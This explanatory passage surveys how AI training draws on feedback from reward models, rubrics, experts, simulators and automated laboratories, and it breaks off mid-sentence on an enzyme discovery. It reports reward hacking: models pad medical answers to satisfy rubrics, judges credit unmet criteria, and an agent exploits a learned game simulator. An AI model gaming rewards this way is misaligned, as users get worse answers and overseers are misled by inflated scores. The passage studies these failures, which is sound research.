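The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, which let the researchers track true quality throughout training. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the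 curve for the true gain as

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the original model as the peak, the gain has fallen to zero. The same curve also fit methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

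A model can exploit rubrics too, even though their criteria are explicit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common error was to credit an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a cruder error, in which judges still credited a criterion after researchers had deleted the required information from the answer.

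A stronger judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, while models that graded without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less relevant.

Part of the problem is that rubric rewards add up points, so a model can score higher by naming more items. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote and the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to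 avoid burying the referral in verbose text. In tests on the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

That study's remedy was to group related criteria and give points for a group only if the answer met all of them and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's. Mehta and Chen's bonus for meeting every criterion works in a similar way. A language model graded both sets of criteria in the fever study, but judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers without a rubric.

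### Feedback that models fail to use

Feedback given in the prompt avoids over-optimization because no model is trained against it, but it helps only if the model acts on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether models do so under nearly ideal conditions. The models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice science and general knowledge, and long multiplication.

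Whenever a solver got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. It then explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver tried again, up to ten times, with the full history in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues compared the final accuracy with a target, the accuracy of an ideal solver that used all the feedback.

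Every solver fell short of the target accuracy. Accuracy typically rose for two to four rounds, after which the gains slowed sharply. Even the best solvers ended 15–25% below the target on the AIME mathematics competition and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Both Claude versions became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. When the task was to apply base-16 arithmetic rules to decimal numbers, no solver got above 20%, although the target was also lower there because the feedback was worse.

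Detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy to 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. With only that minimal feedback, Maverick reached about 86% on GPQA in ten attempts. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that ruled out each rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

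The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why Claude 3.7 never solved certain questions on four of the tasks. Human annotators checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 96% of them. Failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the unsolved questions, depending on the task and the Claude version, and poor feedback accounted for most of the rest.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why solvers resist feedback. Resistance was no more common when the solver had been confident in its first answer, when the question concerned a well-known person or thing, or when the solution needed more steps. Different models did not get stuck on the same questions. Raising the temperature after each failure barely helped. Having the solver write 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried helped more, but accuracy stayed below the target.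 Jiang and colleagues did not test whether training could teach a model to use feedback better.

A later study suggests that copying may be part of the cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message entered the transcript, every model became more likely to write that exact call again. In 19% of cases the failed call became the model's most probable output, compared with none before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the prompt, whatever the error message contained. This fits a result in *In-Place Feedback* (2025), where models adopted more corrections when users edited the faulty answer directly than when they commented on it in a later message. Nobody has yet shown that copying explains the behaviour of larger models like Claude.

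Models newer than those of early 2025 still often fail to act on all the feedback they receive. In *Seq@K* (2026), an annotator checked 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% did not usefully address any of it. Feedback still helps, however. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that on naturalistic examples, a large model fixed 89% of problems with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

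### Whether a model can pass its expert

A model that copies corrections has the expert's level as its target. Judgements of quality allow more, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Suppose a chemist designs a sound experiment half the time, while a model does so in 20% of its attempts. If she accepts 90% of the model's sound designs and 10% of its unsound ones, then the share of sound designs among those she accepts is

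$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

A model that learned to produce designs like these would do better than the chemist. But if she accepts 60% of the sound designs and 40% of the unsound ones, only 27% of the accepted designs are sound, and the model still does much worse than she does.

A teacher can also be useful when it is worse than its student at judging as well as producing. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They called the result weak-to-strong generalization. A common measure, which *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also uses, is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

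$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If a weak teacher scores 60%, a stronger model trained on the teacher's answers scores 75%, and the same model trained on correct answers scores 90%, then training on the teacher's answers has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial fraction of this gap under a teacher at the level of GPT-2.

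The student probably already has most of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, and the teacher's answers mainly indicate which task it should perform. Theoretical work points to a further condition. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), one line of work proves that the student improves on its teacher when it is unable to fit the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality:

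$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon)$$

The misfit measures how much the student disagrees with the teacher's answers after training. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20 plus the small term $\varepsilon$. Disagreement isn't good in itself, but the early proofs assume that the student can represent the truth, so what it fails to copy is mostly the teacher's error.

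The gain is sometimes large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold can cut the student's a hundredfold. They also find conditions under which the student gains nothing. All these results depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If a teacher always rejects good answers that use unfamiliar notation, a strong student will easily learn to do the same.

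### When experts cannot tell right from wrong

The argument that a model can surpass the experts who give it feedback is weakest on questions where their judgements are little better than guesses. In the study by Wen and colleagues, even a majority vote of five experts picked the better of two research ideas no more reliably than a coin toss. An expert who is right 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits of information per choice about which idea works. The same choice may provide a full bit about the expert's taste, so a reward model trained on many such choices would mostly learn the expert's taste.

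Finished research is easier to judge than ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help. But they had dropped promising ideas after small tests and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal activity and, when those failed, concluded that no such method would work.

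The agents received plenty of feedback as they worked, all of it from other AI systems. The reviewer they consulted most never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later considered serious. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews also mixed serious and minor faults, and the agents gave them similar weight. An expert who could tell them which objection was fatal might have helped more than another list of faults.

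Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train them further. They add that their study can't establish this. Both papers reviewed deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have performed just as well.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Since the experts offered no scientific guidance during the work, the study doesn't show how much their corrections would have helped. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which agents outperformed a human comparison at improving weak-to-strong training, a task where a program could score every attempt.

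### Knowledge from earlier experiments

Much of what experts add to the written record comes from direct experience. A physician may insist on a warning because she has seen what happens to patients who don't get it. A chemist may reject a synthesis because she once tried it and it failed, though she never published the result. Their feedback can pass such results on to a model without anyone repeating the experiment.

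The data processing inequality applies to experts too, so a chemist's feedback can't carry more information about an enzyme than is in what she has seen or read. If nobody has measured an altered enzyme, she can only predict how it will behave, using what she may know about related enzymes and how they work. Her prediction may well be better than the model's, but the experts in the study by Sehwag and colleagues were nearly always wrong on the questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment. If a developer rewards a model for agreeing with such predictions, the model learns to predict what the chemist would guess, even when she is wrong.

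## Simulators as a substitute for physical tests

A simulator is a program that predicts what an action would do in some part of the world. A chemist can predict the behaviour of perhaps a few dozen unmeasured enzymes a day, while a simulator can make thousands of predictions. This makes simulators fast enough to score every attempt in a reinforcement-learning run, but the scores are only as accurate as the laws, measurements or text the simulator is based on.

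### Where a simulator's information comes from

Some simulators calculate what follows from laws and constants that people established by experiment. In 1993 the physicist Cris Moore found by computer that three equal masses can follow one another indefinitely around a figure-eight path. Newton's laws had implied this orbit for three centuries, but nobody had calculated it. However, Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's laws predict, because of general relativity. A Newtonian simulation will never show this extra shift, however precisely it solves its equations.

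Other simulators are fitted to measurements. A developer might train a network on how cells responded when researchers suppressed certain genes, then use it to predict the response to suppressing others. The network can learn effects that nobody has an equation for, if they appear in the data. *VCWorld*, which describes a cell simulator built around a language model, attributes the weaknesses of earlier cell models to the quality and coverage of their data and to batch effects (non-biological differences between experimental runs). In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that deep networks predicted such responses no better than simple linear models. More than 1,200 teams entered a competition on the task that year, and Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) still lists accuracy and generalization among the areas needing work.

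A developer can also use a language model to predict what happens next. The prediction draws on the model's training text and on any records of actions and results added in fine-tuning.

The data processing inequality applies to all three kinds of simulator. If the simulator is a language model trained only on the same text as the model it is helping to train, its feedback adds no information about the world. A network fitted to unpublished assay data can add a good deal.

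### From simulated results to new weights

An early system called GLIMO turned simulated experience into training text. Liu and Zhao (2024), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Embodied Environment with Imperfect World Models*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. A large model such as GPT-4 chooses an action in a simplified simulator, for example fighting a monster in a puzzle game or changing lanes on a plain road.
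2. The simulator calculates the result, and the large model uses it to revise its plan.
3. The large model turns the record into questions and answers, such as which of two plans works better and why.
4. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model on this text.

They then tested the smaller models in richer versions of the game and the driving simulator. On three benchmarks, performance rose to between 1.5 and 2 times its earlier level. Some of that gain probably came from the large model that wrote the training text rather than the simulator. The fine-tuned model completed 78% of the game tasks when GPT-4 wrote the text, compared with 51% when the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 wrote it. But the best fine-tuned models also beat GPT-4, so they did more than copy it.

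In the simplified game, extra health never hurts the player. The full game includes a vampire that drains a fixed percentage of the player's health each turn, so players often fight it with low health. A model could train in the simplified game forever without finding a reason to keep its health low. Both versions were software, so GLIMO's results don't show how well such training carries over to a real road.

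In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a reward instead of written answers. Their program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, slopes and pulleys, and the physics engine MuJoCo calculates how everything moves. The program then turns the recording into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The model makes several attempts at each question and earns a reward for each answer within 5% of the simulated value. The training update then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

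The researchers cut recordings short when a body's acceleration suddenly spiked, which could happen when a block hit a pulley and the simulation became unreliable. They also discarded about 15% of the questions because a model could have been rewarded for reaching the right answer through a wrong simplification, such as treating a block and the wedge beneath it as a single body.

After at most 200 training updates, five Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters gained between 4.3 and 7.5 percentage points, or three to six more correct answers, on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The strongest model rose from 35.6% to 40.0%. One of the models also improved on pure mathematics tests, so part of the gain may come from general practice at long calculations. The models had presumably already read the laws of mechanics in textbooks, and the simulator added worked-out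 consequences of those laws. Olympiad answers follow from the same laws, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models got better at predicting how a real pulley with a worn bearing behaves.

### Biological models as verifiers

Biology allows a test against real measurements. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions such as whether suppressing gene A in a given cell type would change the activity of gene B. Their verifier was a small network fitted to experimental results from three human cell lines and used to predict results for a fourth. They call it a soft verifier because it returns a probability instead of a verdict, so an answer it rates 80% likely to be right gets a reward of 0.8.

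They then scored the language model on real experiments using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the real effects and reports few false ones.

| Source of the reward | F1 on real experiments |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 0.23 |
| Predictions of the small network | 0.67 |
| Experimental results | 0.75 |

So most of the gain held on real data. The comparison also slightly favors experimental rewards, because the model in the last row had trained on results from all four cell lines. When Istrate and colleagues withheld the tested cell line from both kinds of training, the two did about equally well.

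They present this as training without additional experimental data, which is true of the fourth cell line, but the verifier was trained on laboratory data from the other three. Training the language model took about ten days on eight high-end graphics chips, mostly to learn predictions that a network with two small layers could already make. According to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Reasoning with cells*, the benefit is that users can question the model in plain language. The announcement also acknowledges that soft rewards risk producing an inaccurate model.

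### Language models that predict what happens next

Sutton complained that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could teach models to predict what will happen in five text environments: household chores, a simulated science laboratory, a text adventure, a shopping website and a collection of software tools. They recorded GPT-4o acting in the first four and used a public dataset for the tools. They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's response to each action.

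Given the true history so far, the Qwen model exactly predicted the next reply 99.9% of the time for the chores, 98.6% for the laboratory, 71% for the adventure, 79% for the shop and 49% for the software tools. Accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 recorded episodes in the three structured environments (chores, laboratory and adventure) and at about 70,000 in the shop. For the tools, it had not levelled off by 160,000. The models' prompts for the chores and the laboratory described the full starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards, which made prediction easier.

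Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks in an environment simulated by the language model, then replayed the same actions in the actual environment to test whether the plans still worked. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when working directly in the actual environment, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal. They left out the tool tasks, which each take a single step.

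| Environment | Qwen as simulator | Llama as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Science laboratory | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Text adventure | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Shopping website | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The shop is harder because the simulator has to invent search results, and a plan to buy an invented product fails on the real site. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Weak agents tended to do worse, partly because they took actions GPT-4o would not have taken, so the training records didn't cover them.

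These results answer Sutton's complaint only for small worlds whose rules are already written into a program. The "real" environments were all software, so the models had learned to imitate other simulators. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, the study also does not resolve his concern that models do not keep learning.

### How errors build up over a sequence

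A simulator predicts one step, then uses that prediction to predict the next. If mistakes were independent, 99.87% accuracy per step (the unrounded figure for chores) would give a 96% chance of completing 30 steps without a mistake. At the shop's 79% accuracy, the chance of completing five steps without a mistake would be 31%. Not every mistake ruins a plan, but each one can also lead to a situation unlike anything in the training data, as happened with the imitators that Ross and colleagues studied.

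For quantities such as position, it matters whether the system magnifies errors or damps them. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $n$ steps, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

Suppose each step of a simulation adds up to $\varepsilon$ = 1 mm of error and multiplies the existing error by up to $L$. For a marble settling into a bowl, $L$ might be 0.8, which keeps the error below 5 mm after 20 steps. With $L = 1$, the limit is 20 mm. For a pole balanced on its end, $L$ might be 1.2, and the error can reach 187 mm. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for one task and useless for another, even if its equations are equally accurate for both.

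### Why the best-looking design is overrated

Simulation errors do more damage when a developer uses the simulator to choose among options. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The design with the top score is the one the simulator overrates most, by about 2.5 on average. Searching 10,000 such designs raises that figure to about 3.9 without finding a better design.

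Real designs differ, of course. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 scores about 3.5 above average, of which half is real and half is error. Searching with a flawed simulator still helps in this case, but the winner disappoints whoever builds it. In general, if quality has standard deviation $s$ and the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true advantage of a design is its apparent advantage multiplied by

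$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

This assumes a fixed list of candidates. Reinforcement learning is worse because it can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, much as it does with a flawed reward model. For example, in 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and it survived for an average of about 2,090 time steps. In the actual game it lasted about 190, slightly less than an agent that moved at random.

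Developers try to rule out such tricks in advance. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) describes rewarding a language model for designing machines that throw a boulder far in a simulated world, and penalizing it for machines that only carry or roll the boulder.

The shopping experiment may contain a milder case. Li and colleagues let agents check purchases in the simulator first and buy only when it predicted success. Checking helped all seven agents, but four of them succeeded less often with up to 50 checks than with two or four. The researchers suggest that repeated checking pushed the agents into unfamiliar behaviour. Selection could also contribute, since each further check is another chance for the simulator to predict success for a bad purchase.

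### Randomization, uncertainty and real measurements

One remedy is to vary the simulator. If nobody knows exactly how slippery a floor is, the developer can use a different friction value for each training run, and a controller that succeeds with all of them is more likely to succeed on the real floor. Ha and Schmidhuber did something similar by making their imitation of the game more random. The agent's score in the imitation fell to about 920, but its score in the actual game rose to about 1,090.

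Researchers tested DrEureka, a 2024 system, on a real four-legged robot. GPT-4 wrote the reward for walking, and a separate control network trained on it in simulation. The system then tested which values of properties such as friction this first controller could cope with, and GPT-4 chose the ranges over which to vary those properties. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that models write for robots and laboratories, reports that a reward found in simulation alone produced a speed of 0.0 metres per second on the real robot. It also reports that without the preliminary test, 15 of 16 choices of ranges led to jerky or unsafe movement. With the full method, according to DrEureka's developers, the robot walked about a third faster than with a reward and ranges that people had designed. GPT-4's weights never changed, so the improvement was in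 the controller.

Randomization covers only properties that the simulator includes. Varying the strength of the monsters in GLIMO's simplified game would not have produced a vampire.

A developer can also estimate where the simulator is unreliable. The usual method is to fit several simulators to different samples of the measurements and rank each design $x$ by

$$\bar{s}(x) - \lambda\, u(x)$$

Here $\bar{s}(x)$ is the average score, $u(x)$ measures how much the simulators disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Averaging also reduces the overrating. In the example of 100 equal designs, four simulators with independent errors would cut it from 2.5 to 1.25. In practice the errors are not independent, because the simulators learn from overlapping data. If an effect is missing from all of that data, the simulators may agree closely on a wrong score.

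Occasional real measurements can correct errors that the simulators share. Weather services feed new observations into their simulations several times a day so that errors don't keep growing. Training on both simulated and real data also helps. With a fifth of the full training data and a prompt to reason step by step, the rbio1 model reached an F1 of 0.72 when it learned from both predictions and experiments, compared with 0.64 from either alone. In GLIMO's tests, most of the benefit of adding data from the target environment came by the time it made up a quarter of the mix.

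When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 simulated designs, that design is overrated because it was chosen for its score. A single new physical measurement of the design can correct this. The measurement played no part in the choice, so even if it is noisy, it gives an estimate that is right on average.

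## Physical experiments in the loop

A simulator can only predict the result of an experiment. Running the experiment gives information that the prediction may have lacked, and it is possible to calculate in advance how much to expect. Suppose an altered enzyme is equally likely to be fast or slow. A chemist has a quick colour test that comes out positive 90% of the time if the enzyme is fast and 20% of the time if it is slow. After a positive result, the probability that the enzyme is fast is

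$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

After a negative result, it is 0.11. To find out what the test is worth on average, let $H(p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about something that has probability $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The uncertainty is 1 bit before the test. The result is positive 55% of the time, so the expected information is

$$1 - \left[0.55\,H(0.82) + 0.45\,H(0.11)\right] \approx 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

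### Choosing a test and getting its result

The chemist can do this calculation at her desk, and so can a language model. If another test comes out positive 60% of the time for a fast enzyme and 50% for a slow one, it gives an average of only 0.007 bits of information. She would have to run it more than 50 times to learn as much as she expects to learn from one colour test. Good reasoning can therefore save a lot of laboratory work.

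A model cannot get the result of a test by imagining it. Before the test, the chemist sees a 0.55 chance that her confidence will rise to 0.82 and a 0.45 chance that it will fall to 0.11, which average to the 0.5 she started with. If a model imagines the test a thousand times using its own probabilities, its confidence also ends up, on average, where it started.

Reading can reduce how much there is left to learn from an experiment. If published results make it 95% likely that the enzyme is fast, the colour test would provide only 0.09 bits of information, and the chemist might skip it. To skip tests safely, though, the chemist needs a model that can identify which of its predictions are reliable, and the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested did not do this.

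The test also gives less information if something goes wrong at the bench. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, sample mix-ups and drift over time among the problems of automated biology. If contamination turns 30% of the colour tests positive whatever the enzyme does, the expected information falls from 0.40 to 0.22 bits. A chemist who doesn't know about the contamination will still raise her estimate to 82% after a positive result, when it should be 68%. A blank run without the enzyme would help her notice the problem, because it should never come out positive.

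In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes each test in biomedicine as slow, expensive and only partly informative. A closed-loop laboratory is meant to make such tests routine by having a model design the experiments, machines run them, and the results shape the next design. The idea is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the first fully autonomous loop of this kind as Adam, a 2009 robot that worked on yeast genes and revised its hypotheses using formal logic.

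### GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published the best-documented study of a language model in such a loop. The task was to produce a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible using cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture contains lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. Because the protein glows, a machine can measure how much of it is in each of the 384 small wells on a plate.

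In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months. "Titer" means the yield in grams per litre. GPT-5 designed each plate, software checked that the robots could carry it out, and the measured yields went back to the model as a data file.

| Round | Mixtures tested | What GPT-5 had to work with | Result |
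|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | What it had learned in training | First working mixtures |
| 1 | 1,656 | Results of round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 3,586 | Further results; some extra ingredients it had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 3,211 | Further results; the internet, a computer and analysis software; the paper describing the existing record; more detailed data; better DNA and lysate | Large improvement in both |
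| 4 | 4,244 | Further results | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 7,809 | Further results | Similar cost, much higher yield |

The project tested about 36,000 mixtures in total. The best one produced the protein for $422 per gram. The previous record, which Olsen and colleagues in Michael Jewett's laboratory published in 2025, was $698.

The cost per gram fell because the new mixture was cheaper and yielded more protein, with each change accounting for about half of the saving. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 per litre and produced 2.4 grams of protein, while the new one cost about $1,280 per litre and produced 3.04 grams.

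Ginkgo's standard protocol, not GPT-5, fixed the amounts of the most expensive ingredients, lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture. The protocol used less of both than Olsen did. If Olsen's recipe had kept its yield with those smaller amounts, it would have cost roughly $560 per gram, about halfway to the new record. However, less lysate normally produces less protein, so GPT-5's choice of the other ingredients may have kept the yield up.

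The comparison of yields is also uncertain because Smith and colleagues took Olsen's yield from the published paper instead of making Olsen's recipe with their own lysate. They had improved that lysate after round 2, so the better lysate may account for part of the 27% rise in yield.

### Separating feedback from everything else

The largest improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 received new tools, new literature and better materials together. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that this makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the gain. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Jewett told *Nature* the resulting recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was difficult to know how much his group's work had helped.

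The best evidence that laboratory feedback helped comes from rounds 1, 2 and 4. In rounds 1 and 2, costs fell before GPT-5 had access to the internet or Olsen's paper. In round 4, GPT-5 used much the same approach as in round 3 but had more results to learn from, and it did better. But testing thousands more mixtures will probably turn up a better one even if the designs ignore the earlier results. To isolate the effect of feedback, Smith and colleagues could have run two copies of GPT-5 with the same tools, materials and number of wells, and shown the results to only one. They report no such comparison. They also don't compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation algorithm given the same data, so the study can't show how much a language model adds to automated trial and error.

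GPT-5 did contribute ideas. It identified NTPs, the energy-rich building blocks of RNA, as most of the cost of the chemicals, and suggested cheaper relatives called NMPs before it had seen Olsen's paper, where the same substitution was important. Buntz calls this some of the strongest evidence that GPT-5 was doing more than a sophisticated search. But Kara Calhoun and James Swartz had published a cell-free method based on glucose and NMPs in 2005, so the idea may have come from GPT-5's training text.

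Scores from a language model could not replace laboratory measurements of the protein. In rounds 0 to 2, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs, and the researchers used the scores to choose which plates to run. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and some from designs with low ones. Costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when nobody used the scores. The researchers did not settle whether the scores had any value.

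The experiments didn't change GPT-5's weights. As with AlphaEvolve, the stored results improved, not the model. Smith and colleagues write that a laboratory like theirs can produce enough data for reinforcement learning, but they don't report any training. Six months of laboratory work would provide enough results for only about one and a half steps of a training run like Xiaomi's.

### What other laboratories have found

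Two other systems had different goals. One is at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and the other, AutoDNA, is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

| System | Who set the goal | What was new | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Staff of both companies | Cheaper recipes for a known process | Set the limits on designs, wrote the robots' protocols, made the lysate, improved the stock solutions, loaded the machines |
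| Chalmers | The researchers, who also chose which hypotheses to test | Effects of amino acids on yeast under stress | Built the system, moved plates between machines, restocked supplies |
| AutoDNA | The researchers, who typed in each task | Coordination of more than 20 instruments | Refilled chemicals, replaced parts, maintained the machines |

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, most of the Chalmers system's hypotheses came from a logic program rather than a language model. The program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns. These patterns, combined with measurements of the chemicals inside the cells, produced 1,933 hypotheses. A language model then designed experiments and wrote instructions for the machines.

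Several predictions failed, and one failure led to a discovery. The system had predicted how glutamate, an amino acid, would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment did not support its explanation. When the researchers gave it the new measurements, the system proposed testing another substance, aminoadipate. Yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The Chalmers team says this is the first demonstration of the effect. This is clearer evidence of learning from an experiment than the falling costs at Ginkgo, because the failed prediction changed what the system tested next. But it is a single example of a fairly simple chemical effect.

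The database also made one experiment unnecessary. The system proposed that proline, another amino acid, protects yeast from formic acid, but the researchers had used proline as a control in an earlier experiment, and those results contradicted the idea.

AutoDNA's published results are about carrying out long procedures. Its agents translated a sentence into a DNA sequence, made the DNA, and later read the sentence back without errors. This took 11,382 machine operations, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. In another test, AutoDNA found a cancer-related mutation in a DNA sample. Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu* explains that clinical tests had already identified this mutation, so the researchers knew the answer was right. Both tests are good ways to find out whether a laboratory works, but because their answers were known in advance,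 they could add little to what people knew about DNA or cancer.

Google has connected agents to laboratory robots to design molecules. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, reports molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets, at concentrations of a few nanomoles per litre. Some molecules are sticky and will bind to almost anything, including the plastic of the plate. Researchers can catch this by testing a molecule against an unrelated protein and an empty well. An agent that received the binding signal without these controls could learn to design sticky molecules, much as a model can learn to exploit a flawed rubric.

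*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) makes the general case for having a laboratory in the loop, which is that the laboratory tests a result's validity outside the model that produced it. This helps only to the extent that the test measures the right thing.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents it as a discovery that its model Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The system, which Anthropic named ART, is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for the enzyme is next to an array, a row of short repeated DNA sequences. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has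 a similar array.

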